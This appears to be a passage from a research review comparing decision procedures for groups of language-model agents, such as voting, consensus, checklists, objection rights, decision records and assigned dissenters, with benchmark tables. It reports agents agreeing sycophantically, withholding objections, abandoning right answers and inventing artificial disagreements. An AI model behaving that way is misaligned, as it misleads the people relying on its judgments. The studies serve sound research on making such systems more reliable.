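Kaesberg and colleagues compared decision rules that put different pressures on agents. The prompts for the consensus rules told agents to converge on a shared solution, while the voting rules kept several solutions open until a later vote. The researchers varied only the decision rule, but each rule combines an instruction, a minimum discussion length and a way of recording the answer.

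The overall result, that voting did better on reasoning tasks and consensus did better on knowledge tasks, came from the smaller of two Llama 3 models. The table gives both models' average scores. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which usually failed to produce a decision.

| Test | 8B model: voting | 8B model: consensus | 70B model: voting | 70B model: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
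| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Two-thirds of voting's 13.2-point advantage on reasoning came from the murder mysteries, and it disappeared with the larger model. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the larger model followed the prompt on this test, both alone and under a consensus rule. The smaller model's low scores were therefore probably due more to trouble following the prompt than to good ideas being lost through early agreement. On knowledge tests, the advantage of consensus shrank from 2.8 points to about 0.7 with the larger model.

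The gap on reading comprehension remained with both models. Some of these questions have no answer in the text, and the correct response is to say so. With the smaller model, voting did better on questions that had an answer, while consensus did better on those that didn't, especially when all agents had to agree. Recognising that the text lacks an answer is a little like noticing a missing requirement, so this result slightly favours consensus. But the consensus groups may just have answered "no answer" more often, which would also explain their lower scores on the other questions.

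The L-MAD results on legal reasoning also depended on model size. Neither study supports a general claim that consensus rules make agents lose good answers.

Consensus rules leave less time for a late objection than simple voting does. On MMLU, 80% of discussions under the majority-consensus rule and 59.5% of those requiring unanimity ended after the first turn. Under simple voting, 99.3% ended in the third turn, the first in which agents could vote. With a majority rule, the project and systems agents could end the booking discussion by agreeing after one turn, before the clinic agent had connected its note with the outage.

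Extra turns help only if agents use them to raise new points. In Kaesberg and colleagues' tests, longer discussion did not generally improve accuracy. But no agent was given a fact to raise late in the discussion, so the tests do not show how often a short discussion would have ended before an agent could raise one.

### Challenging a final answer

Kaesberg and colleagues came closest to testing closure in a follow-up experiment. They showed each agent "the final answer generated by the discussion", told it to evaluate the answer critically, and asked whether it agreed. Agents that disagreed could propose a new solution. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the discussion or information from Wikipedia. As a check, the researchers sometimes substituted an irrelevant or wrong answer written by a different model.

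The agents challenged 99% of the irrelevant answers and 75% of the wrong ones. So calling an answer final did not stop them from objecting, at least when the prompt invited criticism. But every version used the word "final", so the experiment does not show whether the agents would have objected more often without it.

When agents could read the earlier discussion, they challenged the group's answer 10% less often overall, and 60% less often on StrategyQA. Seeing other agents agree may have discouraged objections, but the discussion may also have contained good reasons to accept the answer. Challenges made the answer worse in about 3% of cases on the two reasoning tests and made little difference on the knowledge tests, so the drop in challenges does not necessarily mean that useful objections were lost.

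*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* reports that giving agents confidence scores or additional facts at the vote, after the discussion, did not substantially change their votes or the outcome. The agents may have already settled on an answer, or the added facts may not have been needed to answer the questions. A much stronger test would be to plant a fact that makes the leading answer wrong, such as the clinics' four-hour limit.

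### Last-round notices

A limit on rounds signals closure only if the agents know about it. Shao's runs without early stopping therefore show the effect of when a program stops the discussion, not the effect of telling agents that the end is near.

In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, errors peaked at the first exchange, so many errors arise before agents would be told that a round is the last. Such a notice could still do harm if it discouraged a late correction. It could also help, since an agent with one message left may raise a point it has not yet mentioned.

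Late rounds can also differ from early ones for reasons unrelated to closure. When Ni and Zou repeated every round word for word, agents started to answer "correct" or "identical" by the third round. Among 49 Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to the majority in every round, the score for their original premise fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third, although nobody had told them the discussion was ending. Comparing an early round with a final one would therefore mix the effect of a closing notice with the effect of repetition.

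Accuracy may drop late in a discussion for reasons other than pressure to agree. In one of Ni and Zou's free debates, 648 agents were right in the first round. Later, 414 of them switched to an answer that no other agent had given in that round, and only two adopted another agent's answer. Ni and Zou could not explain the change.

### A summary followed by a yes-or-no vote

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) turned persistent disagreement into almost complete agreement by changing how a discussion ended. Three agents discussed an ethical dilemma in the roles of the decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party. Each first wrote a statement in story form that named the people involved, the likely consequences and the uncertainties. They then exchanged rebuttals and restated their positions.

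In the full procedure, a moderator model combined the three positions into one proposal. Each agent could accept it, accept it with a modification, or reject it. The moderator then wrote a second proposal addressing the requested modifications, and the agents could only accept or reject this one. Cooper and Velásquez compared the full procedure with simpler versions on five dilemmas designed to create conflict, using GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4o as the agents.

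| How the discussion ended | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Debate, with agents choosing from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Debate, with agents free to propose other actions | 9% |
| Moderator's synthesis, with agents free to request changes | 0% |
| Merged proposal, with agents only able to accept or reject | 95.1% |

The last figure covers the 82 debates that reached the vote, 78 of which ended in full consensus. Another 18 debates never produced a synthesis. If these counted as failures to agree, the consensus rate would be 78%.

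The final vote may have been unanimous because agents could only answer yes or no. When they could request changes to the first synthesis, none rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change. They may have been just as unwilling to reject the second synthesis, even if they still had reservations about it. If so, the first might also have passed a yes-or-no vote.

Cooper and Velásquez instead conclude that the agents revised their positions because the new proposal met their objections. By their count, the proposal addressed an average of 2.98 of the three requested modifications. Only four of the 246 individual votes were rejections, and all four came from agents whose interests the merged proposal damaged. One of them represented future pedestrians in a dilemma about self-driving cars. This explanation depends on the count of modifications being accurate, and no human raters checked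 it.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the proposal and the voting options changed together. The agents never had a yes-or-no vote on the first synthesis, and they could not request changes to the second.

Two further tests suggest the result was not specific to one moderator or set of dilemmas. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the moderator instead of GPT-4o-mini, consensus among GPT-5.4-nano agents was 88%, compared with 90% before. In 60 debates on everyday dilemmas, 22 groups agreed before the final vote, and 35 of the remaining 38 reached full consensus at the vote. The paper's figure of 100% "combined convergence" must therefore include the three debates that did not reach full agreement.

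Another test shows that a yes-or-no vote does not guarantee agreement. Cooper and Velásquez used the same five-round procedure on dilemmas they had set aside, keeping the moderator the same and changing only the agents' instructions. The agents reached full consensus at the final vote in 52% of cases with the story-based instructions and in 32% with an optimised version of ordinary step-by-step instructions.

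These percentages are not directly comparable with the 95.1%, because they may include debates in which the agents agreed before the vote. The rejections are more informative. Disagreement remained unresolved in 8% of cases with the story-based instructions and 35% with the step-by-step ones. Agents often rejected a merged proposal in the second version, so the form of the vote cannot fully explain the earlier unanimity. This form of voting may still have hidden some reservations, which the researchers did not ask the agents about in private.

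All of the agents asked for changes to the moderator's first synthesis when they had the chance, so it did not silence them. Other evidence also suggests that summaries can help a discussion. In Li and colleagues' HiddenBench tests, summarizing the facts already disclosed improved accuracy, greatly so for one model. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) similarly uses summaries to reduce information overload in groups of people. A summary's effect may depend on whether it comes with an invitation to add something or a request for a final decision.

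In the booking example, the clinic agent might ask for a shorter outage, and the moderator might respond by splitting it into three parts on successive Sundays. The systems agent could then notice that bookings made between those Sundays would be missing from the new system. This objection arises only once the proposal is merged, and by then the agent can only accept the plan as it is or reject it over a problem the group could fix. The proposal would also omit record retention because no agent asked for it, so it could satisfy every request and still break the eight-year rule.

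## Do explicit completeness checks recover what was left out?

So far, no step in the hospital agents' procedure makes them look for a missing requirement. A completeness check is such a step. It comes before the decision and asks, or tests, whether anything is missing. It can take at least four forms:

- **An open question.** Every agent must answer "What is missing?" before the vote. One variant is the pre-mortem, in which participants imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why.
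- **A fixed list.** The group cannot decide until it has covered every item, such as the cost, the longest outage and how long the hospital must keep its records.
- **A turn to object or consent.** The discussion continues until every agent has agreed to end it, and an agent that refuses names a problem.
- **A final record with space for objections.** The group decides, but it must write down which objections remain and what would make it reconsider.

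| Check | Withheld objection | Dropped objection | Unconsidered requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Recovers it if the agent is now willing to speak | Recovers it if an agent remembers it or can still read it | Recovers it only if an agent can think of it |
| Fixed list | Recovers it if it matches an item and the agent answers openly | Recovers it if it matches an item | Recovers it if the list's author thought of it |
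| Turn to object or consent | Gives the agent another chance, but the agent can simply consent | Recovers it if the agent insists on an answer | Does not address it directly |
| Final record | Misses it if the record uses only the group's messages | Recovers it if the record covers the early messages | Misses it |

If asked an open question, the clinic agent could state its downtime limit, but it would still be speaking in front of two agents that have approved the plan. A list written by someone who has moved hospital systems before would include record retention even if no agent had thought of it, but the agents would still have to supply the eight-year answer.

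In Li and colleagues' HiddenBench tests, requiring every agent to give a relevant fact and a reason against the leading option seemed to work better than telling agents to share everything, but the two instructions were tested on different sets of tasks. The agents already had the missing facts in their prompts, so neither result shows how well questions uncover a requirement that no agent has.

### A list that blocks the decision

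Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, built a fixed list into a system that interviews patients. A nurse agent asks the questions, then a diagnosing agent reads the conversation and suggests diagnoses. The list, OLDCARTS, has eight items clinicians use to describe a symptom: onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or relieving factors, radiation (whether it spreads), timing and severity.

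The nurse agent labels each question with the item it covers, and a program ticks that item off. If the nurse agent tries to hand over the patient after covering only five items, the program blocks the handover and lists the other three. Moving on therefore does not depend on a language model judging that it has asked enough questions.

The researchers tested this gate on 150 cases adapted from medical exam questions. A language model with the full case description played each patient, and another model judged whether the system's suggestions included the correct diagnosis.

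| Version | Average items covered, out of 8 | Cases with the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, one diagnostic attempt | 2.4 | 38.0% |
| Gate, one diagnostic attempt | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Gate, five diagnostic attempts | 6.7 | 49.3% |

The gate made the interviews much more complete, but the number of correct cases fell from 57 to 49. A drop of eight cases could be due to chance, but the fuller interviews did not help. Accuracy was also four percentage points lower with the gate in the runs with 50 and 100 cases. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the diagnosing agent did not consistently use the extra information when it had only one attempt.

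They report an improvement of 11.3 percentage points for the complete system, the difference between the first and last rows. But a case counted as correct for the last version if any of its five attempts included the right diagnosis. They did not run five attempts without the gate, so the whole improvement could come from the extra attempts.

Human groups can also collect information without using it. In a study by Alsobay and colleagues, a language-model facilitator increased information sharing but did not significantly change the groups' decisions. Agents may behave differently, since those in HiddenBench nearly always chose correctly once their messages contained all the facts. A completeness check may therefore help most when the missing fact clearly settles the question, as in HiddenBench, and less when the group must weigh it against many others.

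The gate's completeness score also has weaknesses. The program ticks an item as soon as the nurse agent asks about it, before the patient replies, so an item counts as fully covered even if the patient answers "I'm not sure". The program does not count questions without a label, and its reminders in the evaluation stressed the label format, so some of the rise from 2.4 items may come from better labelling. The interviews stopped after 15 turns, and the diagnosis then went ahead even if items were missing. The researchers give this limit as the main reason the average stayed below eight.

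A checklist can recover only the omissions its author anticipated. None of the eight OLDCARTS items covers which medicines the patient takes. Srivastava and colleagues introduce their work with two failures, and in one of them a system recommends a drug despite a possibly serious interaction with another. An interview could cover all eight items without mentioning that other drug. Their design leaves such dangers to a drug-checking tool and a safety reviewer, but they did not include the reviewer in the evaluation.

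For the booking plan, a general checklist for software purchases might cover price, security and support but not record retention. The hospital could add that item after its first mistake, but that would only help with later decisions. Even so, whoever writes the list can draw on experience that extra copies of one model would not add.

### A discussion that any participant can keep open

An agent whose point has gone unanswered needs a way to stop the group from moving on. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) designed such a mechanism for groups of human or software experts in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*. In an inquiry dialogue, the participants work together to find an answer that none of them is assumed to know beforehand.

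In the researchers' invented example, a psychologist, a general practitioner and an endocrinologist discuss a patient with fatigue. The psychologist recommends three thyroid tests: TSH, T4 and T3. The endocrinologist agrees to TSH and T4, does not mention T3, and proposes to end the discussion. The general practitioner consents, but the psychologist refuses and asks about T3. The endocrinologist asks why the psychologist recommended it, then explains why it is unnecessary at this stage, and all three agree to end.

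Letting a participant refuse to end the discussion is well suited to dropped objections, because that participant can point to the earlier statement nobody answered. In the booking discussion, the clinic agent could refuse to end until someone explained how the clinics would cope with twelve hours offline. The T3 test, by contrast, was not forgotten, because the group gave a reason for leaving it out of the final plan.

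A bigger problem is that agents sometimes withhold objections, which makes their silence weak evidence of consent. Shaheen and colleagues assume that participants are assertive, so when the discussion ends, their rules treat everyone as agreeing with anything they did not challenge. The researchers warn that an unassertive agent could end up committed to beliefs that contradict its own knowledge. If the clinic agent kept quiet, the record would list it as supporting the twelve-hour outage.

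The rules also require participants to ask for the reasons behind a recommendation before they argue against it. This slows the discussion, but it marks the recommendation as disputed. In another version of Shaheen and colleagues' example, the endocrinologist argues against the T3 test without first asking for the reasons behind it, and the psychologist accepts the argument. But the test stays on the list of agreed recommendations because nobody formally questioned it. The record of a decision can therefore be wrong even when every participant has agreed to end the discussion.

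The researchers tried the procedure with six final-year medical students in Barcelona, split into two groups of three. Each group had 30 minutes to discuss a patient with a thyroid disorder through a web application, and each student had different parts of the patient's data. The researchers then interviewed the students about how useful and easy to use the application was. Because both groups used the new procedure, this small usability study cannot show whether the right to refuse recovers more objections than ordinary discussion. It also cannot show how language models would use that right.

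### Letting a lone objection stand

Silence has the opposite effect in *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its agents, called jurors, look for faulty steps in written solutions to difficult problems. Each juror first independently lists the faults it finds. The jurors then discuss their lists, led by a moderator that sees their messages but not the problem or the solution. Every juror must speak at least once per round.

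The discussion ends when a full round brings no new argument, when all jurors agree, when they start repeating themselves, or when it reaches a turn limit. A fault goes into the final list if a majority of jurors supports it, or if one juror raised it and nobody contested it. Under this rule, the clinic agent's downtime limit would stay on record even if no other agent took it up, unless one argued against it.

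The main test used 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems, in which people had marked about 780 steps as faulty. The table shows the results for a jury of five small and medium-sized open models. The counts are approximate and calculated from the reported percentages.

| How the jury combined its findings | Faulty steps found | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best single juror, for comparison | 390 | 70 |
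| Faults listed by a majority | 300 | 25 |
| Faults listed by any juror | 610 | 215 |
| Discussion | 605 | 165 |
| One model reviews all the lists | 555 | 115 |

Requiring a majority of jurors to flag a step removed most of the false alarms but also about half of the real faults, because jurors rarely flagged exactly the same steps. A decision record that kept only objections with majority support would probably have the same weakness. Pooling the jurors' separate lists recovered as many faults as discussing them did. Discussion mainly helped by removing about a fifth of the false alarms.

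Discussion helped a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b more. Their pooled lists contained 74.1% of the faulty steps, and their list after discussion contained 78.6%, with about the same proportion of false alarms. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that discussion brought out faults that none of the copies had listed. Agents can therefore sometimes recover a point that all of them missed at first. But every juror could read the text that contained these faults, while the hospital's agents have no text that contains the record-retention rule.

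In the version where one model reviewed all the lists, it had to verify each fault, merge duplicates, and add any real fault that the whole jury had missed. Its final list contained fewer real faults than the pooled lists, so it must have removed more real faults than it added. This result does not show how well asking for missing faults would work alone, because the model also had to reject unsupported faults.

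These comparisons do not isolate the effect of making every juror speak or of keeping uncontested faults. Jurors are also asked only to find faults, so they have less reason to keep quiet than agents told to reach agreement in a group decision.

Using cheap models can keep the cost of these checks low. Running three copies of gpt-oss-120b on the 200 solutions, including their discussion, cost $12.35. One pass by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and found 62.5% of the faults, though it raised proportionally fewer false alarms.

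### A record of what remains unresolved

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, combines several checks in a procedure called Deliberative Collective Intelligence, or DCI. It uses four agents: one defines the problem, one proposes options, one challenges them, and one combines the results. They work through five phases:

1. They establish the question, its limits and what is uncertain.
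2. Each agent gives its first view before reading the others'.
3. The agents respond to one another.
4. They turn the discussion into a few options and a list of open disagreements.
5. They close with a decision and a statement of what remains uncertain.

Every contribution has one of 14 types. For example, an agent can "propose" an option, "challenge" a claim, "ground" a point in evidence, or "update" its own position. Each type has suggested replies. For a summary, these include pointing out an omission, which would give the clinic agent a chance to raise downtime if the summary left it out. Open disagreements have their own section in a shared workspace, so they remain visible even if nobody repeats them.

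The agents then score the best options against several criteria. For each criterion, DCI multiplies an agent's score by its confidence, the strength of its evidence and the relevance of its role, and adds up the results. Suppose the three booking agents use a single criterion and the last two factors are equal to 1. The project and systems agents each give "approve" 8 points and "reject" 3, the clinic agent gives them 1 and 10, and all three have a confidence of 0.9:

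approve = 0.9 × (8 + 8 + 1) = 15.3

reject = 0.9 × (3 + 3 + 10) = 14.4

"Approve" wins, although the clinic agent has information about a condition that makes the plan unworkable. If its confidence were only 0.5, the totals would be 14.9 and 10.4, and the gap would be larger. Adding up scores treats a broken requirement as one disadvantage among others and gives less weight to an agent that is right but has low confidence.

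A DCI session can end when one option has a clear lead, when enough agents support it, or when no blocking objection remains. Any one of these is enough, so a group can adopt a plan despite a blocking objection. If none holds after the last round, the program chooses a winner by fixed rules, starting with the option that wins the most pairwise comparisons. The default is two rounds. Agents can introduce new options only in the first, but they can still revise existing ones in the second.

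Every session produces a decision record, which Prakash calls a decision packet. It contains the chosen option and the reasons for it, unresolved objections, a minority report with the dissenters' reasoning and confidence, next steps, and the conditions for reopening the decision. For the booking plan, the record could list the four-hour limit as an unresolved objection and call for a new decision if the supplier cannot shorten the outage. It would not recover an objection that the clinic agent never stated, because the program compiles the record from what the agents contributed.

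### Results on 45 tasks

Prakash compared DCI with several simpler methods, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned off. A different Gemini model scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which method produced them.

| Type of task (number of tasks) | DCI | One agent | Unstructured debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile (5) | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
| New evidence arrives late (5) | 9.24 | 9.60 | 8.45 |
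| Policy analysis (10) | 8.55 | 8.82 | 8.03 |
| Risk analysis (5) | 8.48 | 8.85 | 7.83 |
| Competing valid positions (5) | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.24 |
| Software architecture (10) | 8.13 | 8.73 | 5.78 |
| Routine decisions (5) | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 |
| All tasks (45) | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate, a statistically significant difference. About 60% of that advantage came from the ten software architecture tasks, where debate did unusually badly. Over all 45 tasks, the single agent scored significantly higher than DCI. DCI also used about 62 times as many tokens as the single agent and about 25 times as many as debate.

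DCI beat the single agent only on hidden-profile tasks, by 0.31 points across five tasks. But the single agent had the full problem, and in the published algorithm every DCI agent also starts from the same problem statement. The result may show that DCI helps agents combine different perspectives. Unlike HiddenBench, it does not show that the procedure brings out a fact that only one agent has.

The program had to force a decision in 51% of sessions. This is not necessarily a fault, since an openly forced decision is more honest than a false agreement. But it does mean that the record often contains disagreement that the discussion did not resolve. Prakash warns that people who use the decision may ignore the minority report.

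These results don't show whether the record itself helps, because Prakash did not test it separately. Removing the entire closing algorithm, apparently including the record, gave a score of 8.33, slightly above DCI's 8.24. Removing the typed contributions gave 8.32, and removing the agents' special roles gave 8.61. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The comparison is also uneven, because the reduced versions ran on 25 tasks and DCI's 8.24 is an average over all 45. Its average without the routine tasks was about 8.60. If the 25 tasks included few routine ones, removing the closing algorithm or the typed contributions may have lowered the score.

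All DCI sessions produced a decision record, and 98% produced a minority report. The other methods produced no minority reports, but as Prakash describes them, they had no step for writing one. These figures show that agents will write the documents a procedure asks for, but not whether those documents contain the right objections. DCI's answers contained an average of 3.8 objections and 4.3 risks, compared with 7.3 and 10.5 for the single agent and 1.1 and 3.5 for debate. Asking one agent for a careful answer therefore raised more possible problems than the full DCI procedure, although the counts do not show how many were important.

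### Invented objections

Agents given a place to record dissent may fill it even when they have no objection. If 98% of the 45 sessions had a minority report, only one session lacked one, so at least four of the five routine tasks produced one even though these tasks had clear correct approaches. Prakash found agents creating artificial disagreements about simple problems in the session logs, and DCI also scored worst on the routine tasks. Similarly, when Cooper and Velásquez let agents request changes to a moderator's proposal, every agent requested one.

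A pre-mortem carries the same risk because agents start by assuming that the plan has failed. A language model can produce a plausible reason why almost any plan would fail, so the reason alone is not evidence against the plan. It becomes useful when it includes a condition that someone can check.

Wang and colleagues tried to enforce this with their instructions. Each juror had to name the faulty step, quote it and explain the error. It also had to check whether its comment would fit a different problem unchanged, rate the comment's specificity from 1 to 5, and discard anything below 4. By this standard, "the outage could disrupt the clinics" would fail, while "the clinics can manage four hours and the outage lasts twelve" would pass.

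These instructions did not make the jurors better at finding faults. With GPT-5.4, they scored 83.9 on a measure that combines the share of faults found with the share of sound steps left alone, compared with 85.3 for a simpler prompt from the benchmark's designers. The two prompts differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the requirement to be specific.

Specific objections may still be more useful to whoever has to act on them. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had a jury examine 1,920 solutions that the model Nemotron 3 Super had written for competition problems. The jury found faults in 877 of them, although 505 had the right final answer. The model then tried the 877 again with one of two kinds of feedback.

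| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected, out of 372 | Right answers spoiled, out of 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Only which steps were faulty | 146 | 27 |
| Also what was wrong and how serious it was | 181 | 18 |

The explanations led to more corrections and less damage. Some corrections may come from having a second attempt, but that does not explain the difference between the two kinds of feedback. For a completeness check, this suggests asking agents to state the exact limit or rule that the plan breaks, instead of asking only which part worries them.

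Automatic checks can raise too many alarms as well. The clinical system of Srivastava and colleagues also measures how much its five diagnostic attempts disagree. It puts all the suggested diagnoses in one pool, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates:

H = −(1 / log₂ C) × Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here C is the number of different diagnoses and pⱼ is diagnosis j's share of the pool. H ranges from 0 to 1, and the system flags a case as uncertain if H is above 0.5. The average H was 0.93, so at least 85% of the cases were above the threshold.

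The formula helps explain the high scores. Suppose all five attempts list the same three possible diagnoses. Each diagnosis then makes up a third of the pool, so H = log₂ 3 / log₂ 3 = 1. Five attempts in perfect agreement would get the highest possible disagreement score, and the safety reviewer would receive the same warning as if every attempt had given a different answer.

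## Does it help to assign a dissenter or have agents answer alone?

An agent assigned to disagree has less reason to go along with the others. In the booking discussion, a fourth agent could be told to challenge the plan as soon as the other three approve it. Limiting what agents read from each other can also protect objections, because each agent keeps working on its own answer. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on questions with an answer key, so the results show whether a group got more answers right but not whether it noticed a missing requirement.

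### A dissenter for medical teams

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, studied what they call silent agreement, in which medical agents settle on a diagnosis without debating it or considering alternatives. They looked for it in two existing systems, MedAgents and MDAgents, using hard questions from two medical datasets. They then built their own system with an assigned dissenter.

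| System | MedQA: silent, all questions | MedQA: silent, wrong answers only | PubMedQA: silent, all questions | PubMedQA: silent, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents | 64.0% | 61.9% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| MDAgents | 61.0% | 68.1% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| With the dissenter | 17.0% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 14.3% |

Silence was common in both existing systems, and the researchers call it a dominant type of failure. But it was almost as common across all questions as among the wrong answers, partly because most answers were wrong. Even so, silence in MedAgents was slightly rarer among the wrong MedQA answers than overall, which is hard to reconcile with the significant link between silence and errors that the paper reports for both systems. Nobody asked the silent agents what they thought in private, so their silence doesn't show that they withheld objections.

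The researchers call their dissenter the Catfish Agent, after a story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving. A moderator agent first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced, and this rating decides how freely the dissenter can act:

- In a basic case, the moderator makes a diagnosis alone. The dissenter reviews the reasoning and comments only if it finds a problem.
- In an intermediate case, several specialist agents first give their own diagnoses and then discuss them in turn. The dissenter has a fixed specialty and steps in when it detects weak reasoning or silent agreement.
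- In an advanced case, several teams work one after another. The dissenter moves between them, chooses its own specialty, and can challenge any team. The team members have to respond.

The dissenter also adjusts its tone. If the agents are converging on thin evidence, it gently invites them to consider more possibilities. If they reach a conclusion without solid support, it asks pointed questions. If they agree quickly and uncritically, it openly disputes their reasoning. An intermediate discussion can end once two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement.

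Wang and colleagues then tested parts of the design on MedQA with GPT-4o. They measured silence only in the intermediate cases and counted a case as silent if no agent responded during the discussion.

| Version | Accuracy, all cases | Silent intermediate cases | Right answers in the other intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dissenter | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| Dissenter advises only the moderator | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
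| Dissenter joins only the team | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Dissenter does both, in a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Dissenter does both, with adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

Accuracy increased as agents became less likely to stay silent. Some of the drop in silence comes from the design, since a challenge invites a reply. The number of intermediate cases also varied between versions, so the last two columns do not compare the same cases. The counts are too small to show whether the discussions themselves improved.

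### Was it the dissent or the extra computation?

A system with a dissenter produces more text and gives its agents more chances to revise their answers. Either could raise accuracy even if the disagreement itself doesn't help.

Comparing the full system with a single model answering alone cannot separate these effects. Across nine sets of hard medical questions, o3-mini averaged 28.0% alone and 45.2% as the model behind every agent in the full system. Comparing the full system with the two existing medical systems cannot separate the effects either, because those systems were weak baselines. With GPT-4o, MedAgents averaged 20.0% and MDAgents 16.1%, compared with 18.0% for the model alone.

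Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then improves it, is a better comparison because it also involves revision. With GPT-4o, Self-Refine averaged 26.9% and the system with the dissenter averaged 32.8%. Nearly half of that lead came from one of the nine datasets, PubMedQA, where Self-Refine scored 13% and the system with the dissenter scored 37%. On the general medical questions from MMLU, Self-Refine scored higher, at 34.2% against 28.8%.

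Wang and colleagues did not match computation in these comparisons. A fairer test would replace the dissenter with an agent that writes equally long comments but has no instruction to disagree. The closest they came is the neutral-tone version, which has the same number of agents in the same places and scored five percentage points lower than the full design. Its neutral agent still dissents, so this comparison tests only the effect of tone.

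### Agreeable and resistant debaters

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) changed how readily the debaters agree instead of adding a dissenter. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. A sycophantic debater gives up a right answer to match another agent's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a debater's confident answer without evaluating it.

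Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. Among debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right, it is the share that do not end with every agent right. If 100 debates start this way and 40 end with all agents right, 35 with all agents wrong and 25 still divided, the rate is 60%. The rate therefore includes debates in which agents hold their positions to the end, which is the opposite of sycophancy. This matters most with two debaters, because they cannot outvote each other. Two Llama 3.3 agents had a rate of 86.36% on commonsense questions, but that figure does not show how often one of them gave in.

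For a second, more direct measure, GPT-5-mini read the debates and scored each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echoing). Across set-ups, agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation is expected, since changing an answer to match another agent's counts towards both measures. For judges, the correlation between the echoing score and the collapse rate was 0.64.

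To find the best mix, Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if that makes its answers less accurate. They tried every combination for two debaters, including debaters with no such instructions.

The worst groups usually had very agreeable debaters. Two Qwen3 agents answering the commonsense questions were least accurate, at 81.98%, when both were peacemakers. The best combination reached 83.87%, compared with 83.62% for two agents without any instructions and 85.50% for a single agent. The researchers tried 45 combinations and picked the best on the same questions, so the 0.25-point gain over no instructions could easily be due to chance.

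Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, which often did best in their tests. But when a Qwen3 agent debated a Llama agent on the commonsense questions, accuracy was highest, at 82.06%, with two troublemakers. The results are clearer evidence against making every agent very agreeable than for any particular mix.

Instructing the judge to be agreeable or resistant made little difference, with accuracy on the commonsense questions staying around 86% to 87%. Adding a judge helped pairs of debaters more than adjusting their personalities did. It raised accuracy for two Qwen3 agents from 83.62% to 86.65%.

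### Can assigned dissent be empty or harmful?

Psychologists have raised similar doubts about the devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objection that such a person often doesn't really disagree and cannot represent a minority view that nobody has expressed. An agent told to dissent has the same problem. It cannot tell the group about the four-hour limit unless it has the clinic agent's note.

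Objections without substance waste time, and the group can learn to ignore them. Pitre and colleagues found no detectable benefit from roles such as "skeptic", and Prakash's agents invented disagreements about simple problems. The group can also ignore good objections. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the Catfish Agent proposed other diagnoses, but the moderator kept its incorrect first answer.

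More worryingly, a dissenter may talk a group out of a right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) warn in *The Cost of Consensus* that forced dissent could do this, though they call the argument speculative. One of Wang and colleagues' success stories illustrates the danger. A patient had diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure, and the first team was choosing between two similar drugs, one of which was correct. The Catfish Agent argued for a different drug to lower the blood pressure, and the team switched to it. A second team went back to the correct drug, and the moderator kept it after another challenge.

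The group recovered in this case, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often the dissenter turned right answers into wrong ones. A persuasive dissenter might do so often, since plausible false arguments misled GPT-4o in most of the cases that Hao and colleagues selected.

The best reply to this objection is that agreement also spoils right answers, so a dissenter should be judged by its net effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the dissenter, so improvements elsewhere in the system outnumbered any right answers it spoiled. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the lowest scores usually came from agreeable debaters, not resistant ones.

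A dissenter can also do less harm by asking questions instead of defending a rival answer. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, the moderator had chosen a CT scan for a pregnant woman with a suspected blood clot in her lung. The dissenter pointed out the radiation risk to the fetus, and the moderator switched to the correct scan. The objection was useful because it rested on a fact the moderator could check. For the booking plan, a dissenter could ask how long each department can work without the system. The dissenter could ask this without seeing the clinic agent's note, and the clinic agent could use the note to answer.

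### Debating compared with revising alone

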